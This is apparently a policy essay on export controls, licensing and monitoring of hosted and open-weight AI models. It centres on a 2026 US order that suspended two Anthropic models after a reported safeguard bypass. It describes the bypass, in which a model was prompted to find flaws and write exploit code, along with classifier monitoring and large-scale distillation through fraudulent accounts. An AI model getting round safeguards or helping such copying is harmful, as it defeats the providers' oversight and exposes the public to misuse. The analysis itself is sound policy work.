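In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, added controls related to intrusion software. Its members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software roughly as software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls covered the tools and technology for creating and operating such software, but not the software itself,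 to spare ordinary users whose devices had been infected.

That still covered much of what defenders do. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then sends the details to a vendor in another country. When BIS proposed US rules in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a bug. The US government renegotiated the entry at Wassenaar, whose members agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response. BIS published its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry.

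An equally slow agreement on model weights would be useless. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, so any model on the list would be obsolete long before the members finished writing the rules. China, which produces many of the leading open-weight models, also isn't a member of Wassenaar.

The entry did give governments some hold over companies that wanted to operate openly. Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, operated openly, with an address, staff and customers under contract. In 2016 Italy revoked its general export licence, so it had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. But Chatham House notes that brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the spyware trade expand despite such controls.

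### How weights differ from encryption

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* compares the risks of open-weight models to those of open-source encryption, and asks whether restricting one provider controls the capability or only determines who can use it easily. The comparison is fair for weights that people have already downloaded, because both are digital files with many legitimate uses and governments can't recall either. Controls on weights may also raise First Amendment problems, as controls on encryption did. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

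The comparison with encryption is weaker for models that nobody has published yet. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description of the mathematics, and enthusiasts printed one algorithm on a T-shirt. Training a leading AI model is so expensive that only a few organisations can do it, and governments know who most of them are. A government that controls those organisations' chips or weights can therefore affect the supply of models, which was never possible with encryption.

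Encryption also ran on any home computer, whereas the most capable open-weight models need specialised hardware. However, attackers can rent this hardware instead of buying it. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, renting 64 accelerators costs $128 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford for an afternoon. Smaller models are also improving, and QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026) describes capable open-weight models moving from data centres to laptops and mobile devices. Hardware therefore limits how many people can use the best open-weight models at once, but does little to stop a single attacker.

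AI models fall behind within months, so someone who wants to match the frontier needs a steady supply of new ones, which a government can still interrupt after failing to stop the first. By contrast, a good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s still resists a brute-force search today, so someone who obtained it once never needed a replacement. Cutting off the supply of new models only helps where the danger depends on being ahead. This is the case for attacking software, because an old model becomes less useful as developers patch the flaws it can find. It doesn't help if an old model can already explain how to make a pathogen, since the explanation will work just as well ten years later.

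### Where controls can still affect open-weight models

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, begins with a June 2026 order requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An order could not have switched off a model that thousands of people had already copied to their own machines.

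Model weights are easiest to control before they are published. A government can require a developer in its jurisdiction to get a licence before releasing them, as China proposed in October 2026 for some AI technology. Just Security argues that export controls on US open models would end open access, because developers would have to identify everyone who downloads them, and would do little about domestic misuse. US controls also wouldn't affect Chinese releases. They make most sense for a model with a dangerous capability that no other open-weight model has.

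Foreign developers are harder to reach, but many of them still depend on US technology. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposals to tighten chip controls, act against large-scale copying of models and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. The first two would make it harder to train the next open-weight model, though Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker competition. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren expected the US government to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. That would cut a company off from US chips and software, but people could keep using the models it had already published.

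Slowing foreign releases delays defenders as well as attackers, and Commey's model allows a rough estimate of how much. In the invented breakdown of his baseline, foreign releases account for 0.5 of the attackers' substitution rate of 0.95 a year. If they also account for 0.5 of the defenders' 0.70, and tighter chip controls halve the rate of those releases, the attackers' average wait rises from 1.05 to 1.43 years and the defenders' from 1.43 to 2.22. This delays defenders by nine and a half months and attackers by only four and a half, because defenders don't steal models and so have fewer other ways to get one. A government that tightens chip controls to slow open-weight models would need to give defenders another source of models.

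## Licensing and screening access to hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can admit defenders, turn other people away and monitor how everyone uses the model. Licensing turns some of those choices into legal requirements. The US government tried this in June 2026 with an order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that lasted 18 days.

### What a licence has to do

Under a licensing system for hosted access, someone has to identify the user, judge the risk, grant or refuse access, and monitor use afterwards. The government can set the rules and leave most of this work to the provider, much as banks check their customers for money laundering.

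A licence is granted to a person or organisation, and an email address and a payment card aren't enough to identify one. The provider therefore needs an official document from an individual, or ownership records from a company. Anthropic already made some checks of this kind. It didn't offer its models in China, and from September 2025 it also refused companies elsewhere that were majority-owned from China. When a company builds a hosted model into its own products, the provider may know nothing about the people who type the requests.

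Whoever screens applicants must decide which facts about them predict harm. If dangerous applicants are rare, even an accurate screen will refuse far more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of a million applicants would misuse the model, and that the screen refuses 90% of them and 2% of everyone else (invented figures). It would keep out 90 misusers, let in 10 and refuse about 20,000 people who meant no harm. Requiring a licence only for a model's most dangerous abilities would affect fewer people, since most users never ask for them. OpenAI did something similar when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

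Decisions also have to be quick, because at Commey's baseline rates, a three-month wait for approval would cut the defenders' chance of finishing first within a one-year window from 70% to 53%. If the provider or government wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant needs to know why and have somewhere to appeal.

Monitoring can catch some of the people the screen wrongly admits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company monitors Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that disguised attacks would be less likely to get through. The company also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and it requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

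### The June 2026 order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attributing US leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order lets developers of "covered frontier models" give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners, who also get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

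The order responded to concerns that AI models could find unknown flaws, write exploits and run complex cyber operations with little human help, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test for deciding which models the system covered. The order stated that it created no mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under a different law.

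Press accounts differ on whether the restriction lasted two weeks (Fortune, 2026) or about three (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's announcements establish the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
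| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a US customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The central demand in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter was that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever located (News Times, 2026). US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Toronto, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees.

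Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which applies to a single company and can arrive without warning. It had sent one to Nvidia the year before about chip exports to China.

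Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented Legion in its lawsuit. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, whom the company couldn't identify in real time. Its only remaining option was to switch both models off for everyone.

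Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Customers may need similar checks, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed nationality controls for their own users. These checks would make a nationality rule easier to follow, but they do little against a foreign intelligence service that can use an American's account or set up a company in Delaware.

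### How serious the bypass was

The Amazon researchers whose report led to the order had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts of the danger differ. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, describes press reports of a bypass that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in a particular piece of software. The government had given the company only verbal evidence.

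Anthropic then tested other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the reported bypass added almost no risk, and attackers already had substitutes that the order couldn't switch off.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, but others supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

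Bypasses matter more when they unlock more harmful behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes three types. Minor bypasses unblock requests that were probably harmless, narrow ones unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June, although the company expected people to find some eventually.

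The company is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and officials can agree on when to act. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different attack tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure and probably on the second. It might score much higher on the last, since it needed little more than an ordinary request, but ease of discovery matters little when a technique gives people nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model.

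### The government's case

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fear had some basis. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and a credible company had just reported a way to bypass them.

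On 12 June the government couldn't rule out a worse method than the one reported. A provider can switch a hosted model off while officials investigate and switch it back on afterwards, but an attacker who steals data during the investigation keeps it. A short suspension can therefore be reasonable even if the danger later turns out to be small.

The suspension also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026), said the department had protected US security while keeping the country's lead in AI.

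These arguments support pausing Fable 5 for testing much better than they support the licence requirement Commerce imposed. The order applied to foreign nationals, so on paper Americans could still use a model with a suspected fault. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was not evidence that those defenders would misuse Mythos 5 or share it with others.

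Critics also argue that such controls can't work for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. Many complained at the time that the United States restricted its leading models more than China restricted its own. The blogger thezvi replied in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more capable models need more regulation, and that China restricts its current models more than the United States restricted its own at the same level of capability.

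### Whom the order stopped and whom it cost

While the models were off, the order stopped everyone, including any foreign spies who had access. But Anthropic did not offer its models in China or Russia, so a military-intelligence user there would already have needed a false identity or an intermediary. A nationality rule adds little against someone already lying about who they are. After 30 June, such a user faced the same obstacles as before, plus the new classifier. So the lasting containment gain comes from better safeguards and closer cooperation with the government, both of which Anthropic could have provided without a worldwide shutdown.

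The new classifier wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 then answers those requests, probably less well.

The order took Mythos 5, the strongest tool defenders had, away from them for two weeks, even though they were the people the government most wanted to have it. If their lead over attackers matched AISI's four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models, two weeks would be 7% to 11% of that lead. The real loss was probably smaller. The defenders had only had Mythos 5 for three days, and those in Project Glasswing could presumably still use Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

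Foreign partners waited longer to regain access. The 26 June exemptions covered organisations on a list attached to the letter, and Anthropic described those it could serve again as US organisations. Four days later, it was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. The original requirement had made no exception for allies, so it applied to a British hospital as well as a Russian ministry.

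The exemptions were much more workable than the original requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as exempting the listed organisations' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's own. Commerce had in effect stopped screening individuals by nationality and started approving organisations, which then decided who on their staff could use the model. Officials can check a hundred or so organisations individually, but not the hundreds of millions of people who, according to Anthropic, had access to Fable 5.

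But the letter didn't explain how other organisations could get on the list, and Reddie (2026) wrote that major questions remained open. Members of Congress had already written to Commerce on 18 June to ask what legal authority it had, how it had evaluated the models and what it planned to do in future cases (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

In its final letter, of 30 June, the government reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane object that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process.

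On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and said such reviews weren't sustainable. Commerce hadn't sent OpenAI a public order, but OpenAI may not have seen the request as voluntary, since it had just watched a rival lose its best product in 90 minutes.

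### Copying a model through its answers

Screening also has to deal with customers who distil a hosted model by training their own on its answers. The customer's model can gain some of the hosted model's abilities this way, even though the hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers.

Three US developers described such attempts in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models and that people linked to the company had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model but did not name those responsible. Anthropic then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

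| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which an enthusiastic programmer could reach in a few weeks. Reviewing each account separately would therefore miss much of the copying. Anthropic said that one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

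The three companies didn't immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when it published a paper on R1 in *Nature*. It said it hadn't deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages in its training data contained some text that OpenAI's models had written. Critics of Anthropic pointed out that the company had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books.

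The accusations rest on logs that the accusers haven't published, and counting exchanges doesn't show how much a copy improved. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the six smaller versions of R1. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax were several times larger, so they could have noticeably improved a copy if the answers were useful. The one it attributed to DeepSeek was much smaller.

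The US government later used trade and sanctions tools against such copying. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the government's complaint was about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, so it gives no reason to restrict open-weight models. The objection is fair, because defrauding a provider is fraud whether or not the copied model is released. But publishing a copied model's weights spreads its abilities much further, and a government may reasonably care about that too.

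Identity checks would make copying a model more expensive without preventing it. If a convincing false identity cost $200 (an invented figure), 24,000 of them would cost $4.8 million. That might deter a small company, but it is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. Checks that link accounts with the same owner or payment source would probably help more, because a copier would have to keep thousands of identities from appearing connected.

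### Whether using a model is an export

Distillation also matters to the legal dispute over the June order. US export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. If providing the answer doesn't count as a transfer, Commerce had no power to require a licence.

BIS had previously treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on the BIS website. In 2016 BIS also wrote that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to receiving it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

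Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates an argument from Commerce that giving people access to a model is equivalent to giving them the technology, because they can distil the model. The essay rejects this by comparing models with ordinary software. A programmer writes human-readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover only the source code. Since the possibility of reconstruction isn't enough to bring object code under those rules, the possibility of distillation probably isn't enough to make access an export. The February campaigns also suggest that copying a model takes thousands of accounts, so it would be strange to treat a single question as an export.

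Under another theory, a model's answers are the controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an answer might qualify if it contained information necessary to develop something already under export control, such as a weapon component. That would give Commerce a clear transfer to regulate, but the June letter named two models and didn't identify any such answers.

Another problem was that the order covered foreigners from every country, while the regulation on military intelligence covers users from particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that fears of foreign military-intelligence services had a factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which this ground supported a worldwide requirement.

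No court has settled any of this. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts less than three weeks is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can rule.

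### Free speech

Even if Congress gave Commerce clear authority, a licensing requirement might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI outputs have this protection because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design safeguards, much as an editor does when choosing what to print.

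Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because people can't read much meaning in billions of numbers. Lawfare recounts how Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption algorithm. The department refused permission for both his code and the paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs.

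Another essay on Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to protection as speech, because developers make them from human expression and the models produce more of it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. National security is clearly a compelling interest, but the government would find it much harder to show that a worldwide requirement was necessary to address a narrow bypass.

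Vagle wants any licensing system for weights to include First Amendment protections. These could draw on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and prove that the film was unprotected. The June order, by contrast, set no deadline for deciding on licences and left Anthropic to apply for permission.

Restricting foreigners' access to hosted models also raises the question of whose speech is at stake. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a licence limited to users in other countries would be easier to defend than one that also covers foreigners living in the United States. Americans who lost Fable 5 might have claimed a right to receive its answers. The government could have replied that its order concerned only foreigners and that Anthropic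 had chosen to cut everyone off. A court might not have accepted that argument, because Anthropic had no other practical way to comply by that evening.

### The November rule

BIS has since applied a more limited form of screening to computing power, in a rule on data centres that serve Chinese customers, which it announced on 15 November and which took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 of those chips, nearly 12 times as many as Moonshot recommends for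 running Kimi K3. The rule is therefore aimed at large-scale training and services, and small users can stay below the limit.

The rule also deals with some of the identification problems that defeated the June order. It depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters, which a data centre can check in company records without asking individuals for their passports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries. This makes it harder for those companies to hide behind an intermediary. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, so data centres that want chips have a reason to cooperate.

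The rule's legal basis is still open to some of the same objections as the June order's. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted its existing authority. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. However, the rule restricts shipments of physical chips, which BIS clearly has the power to control, so it may survive a legal challenge that would defeat an order about the use of a model.

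The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the export control on model weights. US export rules therefore no longer have a general category for AI models, but officials worried about a particular model can still send its developer another letter.

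## Where users go when access is cut

People who lose access to an AI model may give up what they were doing, but many will switch to another. How much this weakens a restriction depends on who switches, how good the other model is for their purpose and whether anyone supervises it. Usage data from 2026 suggest that ordinary users switch readily, mostly to save money. No public data show how many dangerous users switch.

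### Gomes's displacement argument

Gomes's argument about restriction without governed alternatives runs as follows:

- People still want the capability after they lose access to it.
- They can get enough of it somewhere else.
- The new source has less supervision than the old one.
- Risk therefore moves to places where authorities see less of it.

He expects people to use AI tools their employers haven't approved (often called shadow AI), to depend more on foreign cloud services, and to move to providers outside Western regulation. His evidence includes the smuggling of Nvidia chips and the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025. He also points to programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on an ordinary computer, where cloud providers can't monitor their use.

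He concludes only that restrictions may reduce visibility "without proportionally reducing risk". A restriction that halved what authorities could see and reduced harm by a fifth would fit that description and might still be worth having.

Users with a settled purpose are the most likely to still want a model after losing access. A spy agency still has its targets, and a business still has customers to answer. Opportunistic misusers are more likely to give up.

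In July 2026, the Chinese company Tencent withdrew the free version of its Hy3 model from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. The response gives a rough idea of how ordinary users behave when they lose access. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型使用熱度稱冠全球 小米MiMo-V2.5最受青睞*, a Taiwanese news report, use of the free version fell by 85% that week, to 1.76 trillion tokens. That is a loss of about 10 trillion tokens, yet total use of OpenRouter fell by only about 4 trillion. Assuming other use would have stayed level without the withdrawal, people moved nearly 60% of the lost work to other models, or to Hy3's paid version, within days. The true share was probably lower, because total use had been growing quickly.

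Whether a substitute model is capable enough depends on the task. Kimi K3 may be good enough for attacking a weakly defended network, but not for writing a full browser exploit. Substitutes also get cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If prices keep falling at a similar rate, a lone misuser can soon afford to run a model that only a well-funded group could afford at first.

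The claim that substitutes have less supervision is the weakest part of the argument. A criminal who buys a stolen key to Claude still sends every request through Anthropic's servers. Companies that choose Chinese open-weight models often run them on American servers. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that Airbnb uses such models only through certified providers based in the United States. OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다*, a Korean column, adds that when people outside China use DeepSeek or GLM, the model usually runs on another company's servers. The hosting companies could look for misuse, although it is unclear how much they catch. The claim holds best for people who run a model on their own hardware.

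Gomes also accepts that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would move even if they had a governed alternative. Such an alternative therefore has less effect on this group than on other users. The group includes many of the people a restriction is meant to stop.

### Measuring a restriction against what would happen without it

Marginal risk is the right baseline for testing Gomes's argument because it takes substitutes into account. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

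Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk. Those studies covered much weaker models than today's, so the finding is out of date, but the review's method still works.

For a restriction, the method compares the harm people do under it with the harm they would have done without it. Supporters may overestimate the benefit by counting every attack that used the model as one the restriction would have prevented, although some attackers would have switched to a substitute. Critics may overestimate displacement by counting every user of a substitute as someone the restriction drove there, although many would have chosen it anyway. Gomes's evidence from Hugging Face has this second problem, because the site's collection of models would have grown even without restrictions.

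The provider's existing monitoring belongs in the baseline too. If the provider already stops most misuse, a cut-off has less left to prevent.

### A break-even test

A simple example, not taken from Gomes or from Kapoor and colleagues, shows when displacement outweighs the gain. Suppose misusers would do harm H with a hosted model if nobody monitored them. The provider's monitoring stops a share m of that harm, leaving H(1 − m).

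The provider then cuts all the misusers off. A share s of them switch to an unmonitored substitute that is c times as useful to them, and the rest give up. They now do H · s · c of harm, so the cut-off lowers harm only if

s · c < 1 − m

Dividing 1 − m by c gives the share of misusers who can switch before the cut-off does more harm than good.

| Share of misuse that monitoring stops (m) | Break-even if the substitute is half as useful (c = 0.5) | Break-even if it is 80% as useful (c = 0.8) |
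|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | Never does more harm | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | Never does more harm | Never does more harm |

Better monitoring weakens the case for cutting off access, because it leaves less misuse to prevent and users who switch to another model escape that monitoring. A provider that catches very little misuse gives up almost no protection by cutting off misusers, no matter how many of them find another model.

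The averages can hide opposite effects on different groups. In an invented example, monitoring stops 90% of what opportunists attempt, and after a cut-off only 10% of them switch, to a substitute half as useful. The cut-off halves their harm, from 10% of what they would do unmonitored to 5%. Monitoring stops only 40% of what sophisticated attackers attempt, and after a cut-off 90% of them switch, to a substitute 80% as useful. The cut-off raises their harm from 60% of the unmonitored level to 72%. If the two groups would do equal harm without monitoring, the cut-off raises total harm by 10%, even though it works well against opportunists.

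The test assumes that the cut-off reaches every misuser. If some use false identities to keep their access, the effect of the cut-off is smaller, but it doesn't switch between helpful and harmful. The test also assumes that nobody monitors the substitute. If the substitute's host stops half of the misuse, that halves the harm after the cut-off and doubles the break-even share.

Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to usefulness. An attacker who needs a complete browser exploit gains nothing from a model that completes 80% of one, so c is zero. An older model may work just as well for someone writing fraudulent emails, so c is close to one.

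The effect of a cut-off also depends on how long misusers take to find a substitute. If they take six months, they do no harm with the substitute during that time, so the cut-off can reduce harm in its first year and increase it later. The test also leaves out what defenders and ordinary users lose, which can be the largest harm when a provider has to switch a model off for everyone.

Nobody has measured m, s or c for any real group of misusers. The available evidence is mostly about ordinary users.

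### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is one of the few places where outsiders can watch people switch models, because it publishes how many tokens each model on its marketplace processes. Its figures show a large move to Chinese models, most of them open-weight. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025 (ARY News, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*).

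US companies have also moved toward Chinese models. According to CNBC figures quoted in Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies*, Chinese models' share of US companies' OpenRouter tokens was 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and above 30% every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60% for July.

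Most of the shift to Chinese models began before the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of twelve months of OpenRouter data, finds that Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March. It attributes the change partly to a wave of new models that performed well for their price. An OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* says Chinese open models are 60% to 90% cheaper.

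Companies that switched cite cost. The US start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and said this would save millions of dollars. *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms*, an article in the Chinese state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was trying Chinese models as defaults to keep costs down. The delivery company DoorDash sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks. Companies that cared about price would divide their work this way whether or not anyone restricted the best models.

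American companies also had new reasons to spend less on AI. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that several US developers were moving from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Amazon, Uber, Walmart and others had capped their employees' AI use or pushed them towards cheaper models.

Price doesn't fully explain why people use Chinese models. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in mid-August and still had the most-used model in October, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Chip controls may also have contributed indirectly, by giving Chinese developers a reason to build models that need less computing power. That would have changed what developers supply, but it doesn't show that users switched because they lost access to an American model.

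OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's figures don't include that use. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports spending data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. In that data, OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate, and the shift to Chinese models is minor. Even on OpenRouter, according to the Korean column, Anthropic has only 12% to 13% of tokens but more than half of spending. Companies seem to send Chinese models a lot of cheap, routine work.

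### Before, during and after the June cut-off

The June order is a better test of displacement, because Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone on a known date. *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席* (宋, 2026), one of Song Xinyue's weekly reports for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, totals the use of Chinese and US models on OpenRouter's weekly list of leading models. The table extends this count with the reports for the next five weeks.

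| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | US models (trillion tokens) | Public access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 June | 14.19 | 3.20 | Not yet released |
| 8–14 June | 18.42 | 5.72 | From 9 to 12 June |
| 15–21 June | 18.81 | 5.76 | None |
| 22–28 June | 20.39 | 4.25 | None |
| 29 June–5 July | 23.45 | 4.28 | Again from 1 July |
| 6–12 July | 27.58 | 6.33 | Available |

宋 found that use of Chinese models rose by only 2% in the first full week without Fable 5, the smallest rise in the table. If many people had replaced Fable 5 with Chinese models, use should have jumped that week. In 宋's figures, it rose by 30% the week before and by 18% in the week of 6 July, when Fable 5 was available again.

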